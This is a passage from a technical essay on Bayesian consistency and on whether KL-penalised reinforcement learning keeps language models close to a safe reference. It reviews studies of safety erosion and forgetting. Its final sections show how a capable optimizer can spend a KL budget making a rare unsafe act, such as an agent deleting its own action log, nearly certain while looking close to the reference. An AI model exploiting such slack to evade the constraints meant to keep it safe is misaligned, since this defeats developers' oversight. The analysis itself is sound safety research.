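The points at zero cause the trouble, although they lie exactly on the right line. The true noise is zero at x = 0 and large elsewhere, and no single hypothesis in the model can represent that. A blend of wiggly curves can come close, because the curves all pass near zero at x = 0, where half the data lie, and spread out elsewhere. Bayes' rule favors the blend because it assigns high probability to the data, even though each curve in it is far from the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. When they fitted the same model without the points at zero, it performed very well.

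Tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power η, repairs the problem. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η by how well the individual hypotheses in the posterior, rather than their blend, predict each new observation. With 100 data points, the method chose η of about 0.4 and the overfitting disappeared. Choosing η by ordinary Bayesian methods did not reduce the overfitting nearly enough. Their simulations are evidence of inconsistency but not proof, because they use finitely many polynomials and data points. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved inconsistency in a related, more artificial problem. In a version with one large but finite model, the posterior did eventually recover, after far more data than a correct model would need.

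In this regression, giving the data less weight helped because the prior was good and the data overrode it. If the prior had favoured the wiggly curves, the same tempering would have slowed any correction.

### Infinitely many parameters

When a process has finitely many possible outcomes, as a coin or die does, the posterior converges to the truth as long as the prior doesn't exclude it. With infinitely many possible outcomes, it may not. In *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, Diaconis and Freedman (1986) recount a counterexample that Freedman built in 1963. The data are positive integers, and the hypotheses are all the probability distributions over them. The true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4, like the number of tosses needed to get the first head from a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. Freedman's prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of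 this distribution, but the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

A simpler prior of the same kind shows how this can happen. For each whole number K, it includes a hypothesis that copies the true probabilities up to K, gives every larger number probability zero, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. The copy with cutoff K has prior probability exp(−e^K), and the remaining 93% goes to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. With K = 20, the copy's probability for any event is within 0.3 percentage points of the true one. But the first number above 20 eliminates that copy, and such a number turns up about once in 315 observations.

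Copies with large enough cutoffs come arbitrarily close to the truth, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability. After 1,000 observations the largest number so far is typically about 25, which rules out every copy with a cutoff below 25. The remaining copies fit the data better than the wrong geometric distribution by about 2,200 nats, but the prior log-probability of the copy with cutoff 25 is about −72 billion. As more data arrive and the required cutoff rises, the prior log-probability falls by far more than the advantage in fit grows, so the posterior converges to the wrong distribution.

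Freedman showed in 1965 that the pairs of a truth and a prior for which the posterior is consistent form a topologically negligible set, so failure is typical in that sense. This is compatible with Doob's theorem, which confines the failures to a set of prior probability zero, because a set can have probability zero and still be topologically large. The prior with the truncated copies gives the truth probability zero, so Doob's theorem does not guarantee consistency at that truth.

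Some Bayesians replied that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's. Diaconis and Freedman therefore examined one that practising Bayesians had proposed for estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution from noisy measurements. It combines a normal prior for the centre with a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for an unknown distribution, for the noise. They centred the Dirichlet prior on the Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with heavy tails. For some well-behaved noise distributions with three peaks, the estimate never converges. When the true centre is 0, the estimate at any large sample size is near a nonzero value γ about half the time and near −γ otherwise. The mean and the median of the data would both converge to the true centre.

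The failure occurs because the estimate comes to behave as if the noise really were Cauchy, whatever the measurements look like. The posterior then concentrates where the average of log(1 + (x − θ)²) is smallest. Diaconis and Freedman sketch the argument for measurements that are always near a or −a, with a > 1. The average is then

$$H(\theta)=\tfrac12\log\big(1+(a-\theta)^2\big)+\tfrac12\log\big(1+(a+\theta)^2\big)$$

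Setting the derivative to zero gives minima at θ = ±√(a² − 1) and a local maximum at the true centre. For a = 2 the minima are at ±1.73. Each measurement adds about 0.22 nats of evidence favouring them over the true centre, and a thousand measurements add 223 nats. Random imbalance between the two sides determines which wrong answer is ahead. Diaconis and Freedman conclude that in high-dimensional problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

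A small change to a prior can make it inconsistent, meaning that the posterior fails to converge to the true distribution however much data arrives. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, show that a prior on distributions over the integers can be consistent for every true distribution, yet become inconsistent when mixed with a single extra hypothesis of positive probability. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* calls inconsistency "the rule rather than the exception" in infinite dimensions, but finds that conventional hierarchical normal priors are consistent in the regression problem it studies.

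Schwartz's 1965 condition rules out these failures by measuring closeness in KL divergence. A truncated copy gives probability zero to numbers that occur, so the divergence from the truth to the copy is infinite, however closely the two agree on common numbers. In the simplified example, only the wrong geometric distribution has a finite divergence, 2.2 nats. The prior therefore gives probability zero to any KL neighbourhood of the truth smaller than that.

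The proof weighs two groups of hypotheses against each other. Let B be the set of hypotheses within ε nats of the truth. Relative to the truth, they lose at most about ε nats per observation, so after n observations they retain a weight of at least roughly Π(B)e^{−εn}, where Π(B) is their prior probability. Suppose statistical tests can tell the truth from more distant hypotheses well enough that the weight of the distant ones shrinks like e^{−cn}, with c larger than ε. Then

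$$\Pi(\text{distant hypotheses}\,|\,x_{1:n})\;\lesssim\;\frac{e^{-(c-\varepsilon)n}}{\Pi(B)}$$

which goes to zero whenever Π(B) is positive. It also shows how long convergence may take. If Π(B) is e^{−1000} and c − ε is 0.1, the bound says nothing until about 10,000 observations have arrived.

Greater accuracy requires a smaller B, which has less prior probability. With d parameters and a smooth prior, halving the radius of B divides its probability by about 2^d, which raises its negative log probability by 0.69d nats. That is 6.9 nats for ten parameters and 690,000 for a million. With infinitely many parameters, the negative log probability can grow like a power of 1/radius. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that two conditions determine the rate of convergence, even when the model is wrong. One is on prior mass and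 the other is on entropy, which measures how many distinguishable hypotheses the model contains. If the negative log probability grows like the inverse square of the radius and the entropy condition permits, the error shrinks like n^{−1/4}. Halving the error then takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times in an ordinary finite-dimensional problem. A formally consistent prior can therefore dominate the data at every sample size reached in practice.

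### When the learner chooses the data

In the cases so far, the observations did not depend on what the learner believes. But an agent that acts on its beliefs sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows an extreme case of this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI's prior gives every computable environment positive probability, so AIXI obeys Cromwell's rule.

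Choose any computable policy π, however poor. Leike and Hutter build a prior under which AIXI follows π. Let ξ be an ordinary mixture of all the environments. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but pays zero reward forever after the first departure. The new prior gives weight 1/2 to ν and ε/2 to ξ. While the agent follows π, both predict the same observations, so the evidence never changes their relative weight, and the posterior probabilities remain

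$$P(\nu)=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},\qquad P(\xi)=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

Rewards are scaled so that a whole future is worth at most 1. Departing from π is worth nothing if ν is true and at most 1 if ξ is true, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If following π is worth more than ε, the agent follows π.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the agent assigns 99% probability to receiving zero reward forever if it departs from its current policy. So it stays with a policy it expects to yield 0.02, even if another action would yield 1. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the construction to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture ξ, by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes departures.

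The dogmatic prior persists for a different reason than the priors in the thermometer example. The two thermometer owners could take readings forever without learning how much of the excess over 20 degrees comes from the room and how much from the bias. AIXI could learn almost at once whether the punishment is real by disobeying once. It understands the value of this experiment but declines it because it expects to lose everything by trying. It departs from π only if it expects so little from following π that it has little to lose. Designers can also add a component that makes the agent explore, or make it optimistic about actions it has not tried.

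*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies a Bayesian learner that has a wrong model and whose actions affect the data it sees. The learner updates its beliefs on the consequences of each action, then acts again. Because different actions produce different data, the hypothesis closest to the truth depends on the action. A new belief can lead to a new action, whose consequences support another belief, and sometimes the learner never settles on one action.

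### The counterparts in reinforcement learning

Each condition has a counterpart in language model training. The table includes the capped weight of the data, which corresponds to a fixed β.

| Condition in statistics | What persists | Counterpart in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Two hypotheses predict the same data | The prior ratio between them | Two responses earn the same reward, so the penalised optimum keeps their ratio in the reference policy |
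| No hypothesis is true | The limits of the list of hypotheses; a good prior may be lost | The proxy reward differs from what the designers want, and training follows the proxy |
| The prior has too little weight near the truth | A wrong conclusion, or a correct one only after very long delay | A response is so rare under the reference that r/β cannot make it common |
| The learner chooses its data | Beliefs about untried actions | The model never samples a response, so no reward can reinforce it |
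| The total weight of the data has a cap | The whole prior, partly revised | β is fixed and the reward is bounded |

In the third row, for example, with β = 0.1, a response that starts at log-odds of −30 and earns one extra unit of reward ends at log-odds of −20 at the penalised optimum, a probability of about two in a billion. The fourth row applies less strongly to a language model than to AIXI, because AIXI's choices have no randomness, while a model that samples its responses can try anything by chance. A response with probability one in a billion has about a 1% chance of appearing at least once in ten million samples.

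All five conditions protect bad priors as well as good ones, so a prior that persists may still be unsafe. When two methods earn equal reward, the penalised optimum preserves the reference model's preference between them, whether that preference is for the honest method or the dubious one. The theorem about dogmatic priors holds for any computable policy, including a harmful one. A developer who wants a safety prior to last has to check that the reference model is safe before making its habits persist.

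The comparison also has limits, and the first is that a reward is not a likelihood. Jewson's review writes the ordinary posterior as the distribution q that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log p(x|\theta)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior})$$

Replacing the negative log-likelihood with −r/β gives the penalised objective divided by −β, so the algebra matches. But the probabilities a hypothesis assigns to all possible data must sum to 1, so assigning more to one outcome means assigning less to another. This fixes how much evidence an observation carries, and rewards have no such constraint. Jewson notes that multiplying a loss by a constant leaves its best parameter unchanged but changes how tightly the posterior concentrates around it, so the scale needs separate calibration. In reinforcement learning, developers set that scale when they choose β, usually based on performance and stability.

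Reinforcement learning also has no true policy to converge to. Consistency means that beliefs approach the process that generated the data, and even under misspecification that process determines which hypothesis is nearest. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own responses, and the reward only determines which ones are preferred. Training can reach the penalised optimum exactly and still produce a model that nobody wanted. The second row of the table is therefore an analogy, because a proxy reward is wrong relative to what the designers wanted, which is not part of the objective.

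Finally, gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its likelihood, so two hypotheses with equal likelihoods keep their ratio at every step. A gradient step can change the ratio between two responses even when their rewards are equal. Suppose a policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, where A and B earn a reward of 1 and C earns 0. If each response has its own adjustable score (the logarithm of its probability, up to a constant), the gradient of the expected reward raises each score in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage over the average reward of 0.7, which is 0.18 for A and 0.03 for B. One step of size 1 changes their ratio from 6 to 1 to about 7 to 1. With a KL penalty, the original ratio returns at the optimum, but a run that stops early may not reach the optimum.

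In a real network, responses share weights instead of having separate scores, so reinforcing one response changes the probability of others, including responses to prompts that never appeared in training. This has no counterpart in Bayes' rule, and it means that a model can lose a safe behavior that the reward never discouraged, or an unsafe one that it never produced in training.

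## The view that a fixed penalty and on-policy training keep a model near its start

On one view, a model stays close to where it started, no matter how long reinforcement learning continues, if the KL penalty is fixed and training is on-policy, meaning the model learns from responses it has just sampled. If the starting model was safe, the trained model should then be mostly safe too. The mathematical argument for this is strongest when the reward is pass or fail.

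### A target that stays put

The penalised optimum π* stays the same however long training lasts, provided the reference policy, β, the reward and the prompts don't change.

A fixed penalty also limits how far the policy can stray on the way. The reference policy has zero divergence from itself, so its penalised score is simply its average reward. A policy with a higher penalised score must have gained more reward than its divergence costs, which means that

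$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})<\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}{\beta}$$

Suppose training at β = 0.1 raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 80% and also raises the penalised score. The policy is then less than 4 nats from the reference on average, regardless of the number of training steps.

Pass-or-fail rewards allow a stronger conclusion. Let p be the probability that the reference model solves a problem, and let a correct answer earn 1 and any other response earn 0. In the formula for π*, no response gets a weight above exp(1/β), while the normalising constant Z is at least p exp(1/β). For any kind of behaviour A, therefore,

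$$\pi^*(A|x)\le\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A|x)}{p}$$

at every β. If the model already solves the problem half the time, the optimum at most doubles the probability of any behaviour, so something that happened once in a million responses happens at most twice. The limit is much looser for harder problems. In the earlier two-response example, only the unsafe response earned the extra unit of reward, so p was 0.001 and the inequality allowed a thousandfold increase.

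The argument requires a fixed reference, which not all developers use, and a β large enough to matter. At β = 0.0001, the same rise from 40% to 80% offsets the penalty for a divergence of up to 4,000 nats. The optimum is still within ln(1/p) nats of the reference, but the penalty gives it little advantage over other policies that answer just as well.

### The safety-drift theorem

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) apply the closed-form optimum to safety. They assume that the model first picks a "token path", a general pattern for the response, and then writes the tokens. Each path r has fixed probabilities g(r) of earning the reward and s(r) of being safe, so training changes only how often the model takes each path.

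At the optimum, each path's probability is multiplied by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and rescaled. Average safety becomes the reference average of s times w, divided by the reference average of w. Because the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, the change in safety is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}$$

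Cho and colleagues state the theorem as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof establishes this equality. If success and safety are independent under the reference policy, the covariance is zero and average safety at the optimum equals its starting value for any β. If safe paths succeed more often than unsafe ones, safety improves.

For cases where independence fails, Cho and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to derive a second bound:

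$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s]\big|\le\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The χ² divergence is the average, under the reference, of the squared difference between 1 and the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Average safety lies between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information. If every path either always succeeds or always fails, the bound stays below 1 for any β above about 0.57. As β shrinks, the bound approaches √((1 − p)/p), which exceeds 1 when p, the reference model's success rate on the problem, is below one half. The table gives the bound at β = 0.1, next to the limit that the simpler inequality above gives for a reference model that is unsafe in 0.1% of its responses.

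| Reference success rate p | χ² bound on the change in safety | Highest possible unsafe probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.0011 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves, so useful training problems include many in the lower rows, where the χ² bound is vacuous.

The theorem therefore depends mostly on the assumption that a path's safety is independent of its success, which is easy to break. Suppose that 1% of paths are unsafe, and that unsafe paths succeed 90% of the time and safe ones 60%. When β is small, 1.5% of paths at the optimum are unsafe. If the problem is hard and safe paths succeed only 5% of the time, while unsafe paths still succeed 90% of the time, the unsafe share is 15%. Cho and colleagues themselves cite reports that safety guardrails eroded in other reasoning models.

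They suggest that a well-designed reward, such as one that is zero outside the target task, makes independence hold. If every response to a request for hate speech scores zero, then w is the same for all paths and the covariance vanishes. But this assumes the request is one of the training prompts, and a run on mathematics problems never includes it. Training on those problems can still change the response through the shared weights, and the theorem does not cover that change.

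### Harmful requests after training on mathematics and code

Cho and colleagues' experiments do test this kind of spillover. They compared six models trained by RLVR, and two trained by supervised fine-tuning, with the models they started from. All were from the Qwen2.5 family of open-weight models and had 7 or 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,418 prompts from five datasets: 178 on hate speech, 40 on controversial topics, 100 on physical safety, 100 general harmful questions and 1,000 from BeaverTails, a broad collection of harmful prompts. One model rated each response's harmfulness from 0 to 4, and another classified the response as harmful or not.

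After RLVR, the harmfulness score fell by an average of 0.019, and the share of harmful responses fell by 3 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, the score rose by an average of 0.828, and the share rose by 25 percentage points.

The RLVR average combines increases and decreases. On BeaverTails, the share of harmful responses fell by 10 and 25 percentage points in the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had given harmful responses to 63% of the prompts. The share rose in the other four models, though by less than 3 points in three of them. The largest rise was in the 32-billion-parameter model, from 9.9% to 15.7%, and its harmfulness score rose from 1.091 to 1.348, a difference of almost five standard errors. Supervised fine-tuning of the same starting model caused much larger increases, with the two resulting models giving harmful responses to 27.5% and 50.3% of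 the prompts.

The two fine-tuned models had also improved far more at mathematics. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, they scored 60.0% and 53.3%, compared with 16.7% for the RLVR model and 13.3% for the starting model. The RLVR model may have stayed safer partly because it changed less. Two other RLVR models improved greatly at mathematics, but they had less safety training to lose because they started from base models that had not been tuned to follow instructions and already gave many harmful responses.

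Cho and colleagues trained their own models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and stopped early, so the runs were short. Their table of training details lists a different dataset, MATH. They followed a recipe from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used about 8,000 problems and reported large gains after 80 to 100 training iterations.

The penalty was also very weak, with β set to 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the larger one. At the lower value, the penalty for a divergence of 100 nats offsets only a hundredth of the reward for one correct answer. The usual GRPO penalty also has the gradient bias mentioned earlier. Shah and colleagues show that adding the KL estimate to both the reward and the loss corrects this bias in on-policy training, up to a constant factor. The results are therefore weak evidence for the closed-form optimum.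 If something kept these models near their starting point, it was more likely the on-policy training or the short runs than the penalty.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy training favours nearby solutions even without a penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty (β = 0). For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and tested them on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less of their earlier ability.

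The earlier example shows why. A policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and only A and B are correct. The always-correct policy nearest to it in KL drops C and rescales the rest, which gives A 0.857 and B 0.143. This policy is 0.36 nats from the start. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that always use B leads to a policy that is equally correct but 2.30 nats away. A model that learns from its own samples trains mostly on A, so nothing in its training moves it towards B.

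Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the nearest fully correct policy. They describe each update as discarding the incorrect samples and then fitting the policy to the rest. The proof requires the available policies to form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class that neural networks do not in general belong to. It also requires each fit to be exact, or the fitting errors to have a finite sum over the whole run.

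Ordinary gradient steps may not meet the second condition, which matters in long runs. In the example with three responses, a single gradient step raised the ratio of A to B above its initial 6 to 1. Over many small steps, the ratio reaches about 33 to 1 when the probability of C has fallen to 1%, and about 100 to 1 when it has fallen to 0.1%. The ratio keeps growing as long as training continues, even after accuracy has almost levelled off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* describes this collapse onto the most likely correct strategy.

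The collapse is harmless in this example because a policy that always gives A is only 0.51 nats from the start. But a single full-length solution may have a starting probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, and a policy that collapsed onto it would be 100 nats from the start. So without a penalty, a preference for nearby solutions early in training doesn't guarantee that the model will stay near its start.

### How well divergence predicts forgetting

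Shenfeld and colleagues also argue that how much a model forgets depends on its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. They tested this on a small network because training the language models to convergence would have taken too much compute. They first trained the network to classify digits and items of clothing. They then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any digit of the right parity as correct, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Across roughly 500 runs per training method, a quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while changes in the weights explained at most 58%. For the language models, KL explained 71%.

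For the same small network, they worked out which correct labels were closest in KL to its original predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends on the distribution the model learns, and that reinforcement learning helps by leading to one close to the original.

The KL in these results averages over the starting model's responses, whereas the usual penalty averages over the trained model's. This makes the KL measured here more sensitive to lost habits. For the model that stops adding warnings, the penalised KL is only 0.69 nats, but the KL in the other direction is infinite. In the small network, the penalised KL was nearly as good a predictor, explaining 93% of the variation.

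Other experiments found a looser relationship between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.52. One fine-tuned version of a model lost 14.0 points on other tasks at a divergence of 3.0, while another version lost only 6.2 points at 47.8. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), larger divergence went with more forgetting on one of two datasets but often with less on the other, though each comparison had only six models. In a small study, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models drifted equally far by another measure, but one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

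*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives more direct evidence about safety. After fine-tuning on GSM8K with a wide range of settings, models scored lower on both safety and helpfulness the further they had moved from their starting point. Larger models lost less. Most settings kept KL divergence below 0.3 nats per token, but over a 200-token response that can add up to 60 nats. So KL divergence is a useful warning sign, but no particular value guarantees that a model has kept its safety training.

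### Why on-policy data protects earlier abilities

Chen and colleagues tested which part of reinforcement learning reduces forgetting. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game. After each run, they measured the average loss on the other tasks, which included two safety datasets. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

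| Training task | Supervised fine-tuning: gain / loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain / loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic game | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

All figures are percentage points, and a negative loss is a slight improvement. Because each loss is an average over several tasks, gains on other tasks could partly hide a fall in safety.

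GRPO without the KL penalty (β = 0) produced about the same gains and losses as with it (β = 0.05), except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, also forgot little, although they learned less. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when Chen and colleagues generated new training responses from the current model at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), but not when they used responses from the original model throughout. They conclude that the main protection comes from training on the model's own recent responses. Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing four training methods, two on-policy and two not.

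Chen and colleagues explain the effect with a simulation in which the policy is a curve with two peaks, one for existing knowledge and one for responses to the new task. Reinforcement learning samples from the policy and shifts the second peak towards the target, leaving the first almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning samples from the target instead, and when the learning rate is high enough to reach the target, it moves some probability away from the first peak. Reinforcement learning's advantage depends on the starting point. When the policy had only one peak, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than supervised fine-tuning, and even with two peaks it began to forget when the target was far away.

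These results support on-policy training much more than the fixed penalty. A penalty can still help when the training data don't come from the model itself. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), adding a penalty to supervised fine-tuning almost eliminated forgetting, though the model learned the new task somewhat less well.

Later work has mostly confirmed that models forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a small model's internal circuits, but that the model learned the new task more slowly. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found negligible loss of instruction following in reasoning models after further reinforcement learning.

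### Forgetting over a sequence of tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier studies had used tasks that were too old or too alike to reveal much forgetting. They trained image-and-text models on five recent tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy, measured on each task just after training on it and on all five tasks at the end.

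| Method | Just after training on each task | At the end of the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GSPO, a related algorithm | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |

Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but it still caused some. Average accuracy on a set of outside benchmarks also fell, from 59.5% before training to 53.1% after GRPO. The KL penalty made the drop smaller in this model, but it did not reliably improve final accuracy across the three model sizes.

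Luo and colleagues attribute this to where developers measure the penalty. It limits drift on prompts from the current task, while forgetting depends on drift on prompts from earlier ones. They prove that the average reward on an earlier task can change by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of a response in tokens and D̄ is the average KL per token on the earlier task's prompts, from the old policy to the new one. With a reward between 0 and 1 and responses of up to 1,000 tokens, the bound reaches 1 when D̄ is only 0.002 nats. Even a penalty measured on harmful requests would have to be very tight before this inequality guaranteed anything about safety.

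### The length of the runs

None of these studies followed a model's safety through a very long run. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models with reinforcement learning for one epoch, and Chen and colleagues trained theirs for two epochs on 10,000 to 13,000 examples. Luo and colleagues' five tasks had about 22,000 training examples in total. For comparison, *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes runs of up to about 700 steps with no KL penalty.

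Longer runs with and without the penalty would test the two parts of this view separately. If the reference is fixed and β is large enough to matter, divergence on the training prompts should level off once the policy nears its optimum. With β at zero, divergence could keep growing after accuracy has stopped improving, as the ratio of A to B does. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether the link they found between KL and forgetting holds for the largest models.

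## The view that a capable optimizer can satisfy the penalty and still misbehave

KL divergence is an average, so a policy can stay close to its reference overall and still use all the permitted divergence on one kind of behaviour. Skeptics of the penalty argue that an optimizer good enough at finding reward will do this, and that the behaviour may be one the developers relied on the penalty to prevent.

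### What a KL budget allows

Take any event A, for example that an agent deletes the log of its own actions. Let p be its probability under the reference policy and q its probability under the trained policy. Sorting all responses into those with A and those without it discards information, which can only lower the divergence, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ge q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

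The right-hand side is at least q log(1/p) minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability q, and that entropy is never more than log 2. Rearranging gives

$$q\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log 2}{\log(1/p)}$$

Making A certain takes only log(1/p) nats. Suppose developers set a KL budget, a cap on the total divergence over a whole response or episode. A budget of 10 nats lets a policy make a 1-in-22,000 event happen every time, and 20 nats is enough for a 1-in-485-million event. The table gives the highest probability that the bound allows for rarer events.

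| Probability under the reference | Budget of 1 nat | Budget of 10 nats | Budget of 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁶ | 0.12 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 1 in 10⁹ | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.999 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

A policy can come close to these limits. If A has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy and the KL budget is 10 nats, the highest probability a policy can give A is 0.76. The policy that reaches this maximum raises the probability of A and leaves all other responses in their original proportions, so someone who looked only at responses without A could not distinguish it from the reference policy.

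The columns fall slowly because the bound depends on the logarithm of p. Safety training that makes a behaviour a thousand times rarer adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence needed to make it certain, however common the behaviour was originally.

Most developers who use a KL penalty set its coefficient β rather than a KL budget, but β implies a budget. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that beats the reference on the penalised objective has a KL divergence from it of less than 10 nats at β = 0.1 and less than 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. But training will make A common only if A earns reward, directly or as a step towards something that does.

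### Adding up over a long episode

A large total divergence can look negligible when KL is reported per token. At 0.001 nats per token, a 20,000-token episode has a total of 20 nats, enough for the 1-in-485-million event. Doubling the length at the same rate gives 40 nats, enough for an event of probability about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁷. So an agent doing long tasks has far more room for improbable behavior than a chatbot with the same average KL per token.

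The total KL divergence over an episode matters because a policy can diverge unevenly. The total is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so a policy can use 20 nats in the first line and none afterwards. This is easy for a language model, which predicts each token from the text so far. Once a document has started in an unusual way, the reference model assigns high probability to more of the same, so continuing adds almost nothing to the divergence. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, therefore advise developers to think about total KL instead of KL per token.

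### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Cohen and colleagues' main argument concerns the reference policy, a pretrained model that predicts what people would write. Developers may trust those people to avoid certain actions, but the penalty measures distance from the model's predictions, so a policy can stay close to those predictions and still act very differently from the people.

Suppose a person never takes some action, an imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the trained policy copies the imitator exactly. The divergence from the person to the imitator is 0.001 nats, and the divergence from the policy to the imitator is zero. But the divergence from the policy to the person is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action the person never takes. The triangle inequality would rule this out for an ordinary distance, but KL divergence does not obey it.

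Training an imitator on human text minimises the KL divergence from the person to the imitator, which only weakly penalises the imitator for doing things the person would not do. An imitator that took a forbidden action half the time and otherwise matched the person would have a divergence of only 0.69 nats.

Even a sound imitator can assign this extra probability. Suppose a Bayesian imitator starts with a uniform prior over how often a person takes an action, then sees the person decline it 1,000 times. It puts the chance that the person takes the action next time at 1 in 1,002, which is reasonable on that evidence. But a policy that is certain to take the action then incurs a KL penalty of only 6.9 nats. Even if the imitator has seen a million refusals in the same situation, the penalty is only 13.8 nats.

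### How an unprecedented event lets the optimizer in

For new situations, Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised imitator, written ξ, which has watched trusted people act and predicts what they would do next. The imitator is based on Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction in which every computable predictor is a hypothesis. Each hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program in bits, so shorter programs get more weight.

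Let E be an event that has never happened in the history so far and now happens for the first time. Let U be the agent's utility function, which in reinforcement learning is the sum of its rewards. Write K(·) for the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something. Then for any value v below the best achievable, there is a policy that achieves more than v and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)<\Delta\log 2,\qquad \Delta=d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(\text{history}))$$

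(The printed theorem divides by log 2, but its proof multiplies by it.) The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. The last term accounts for specifying one number that the search needs, which is the target value times the probability that ξ gave to the history. Cohen and colleagues point out that one can choose v to make this number simple, perhaps with some loss of value.

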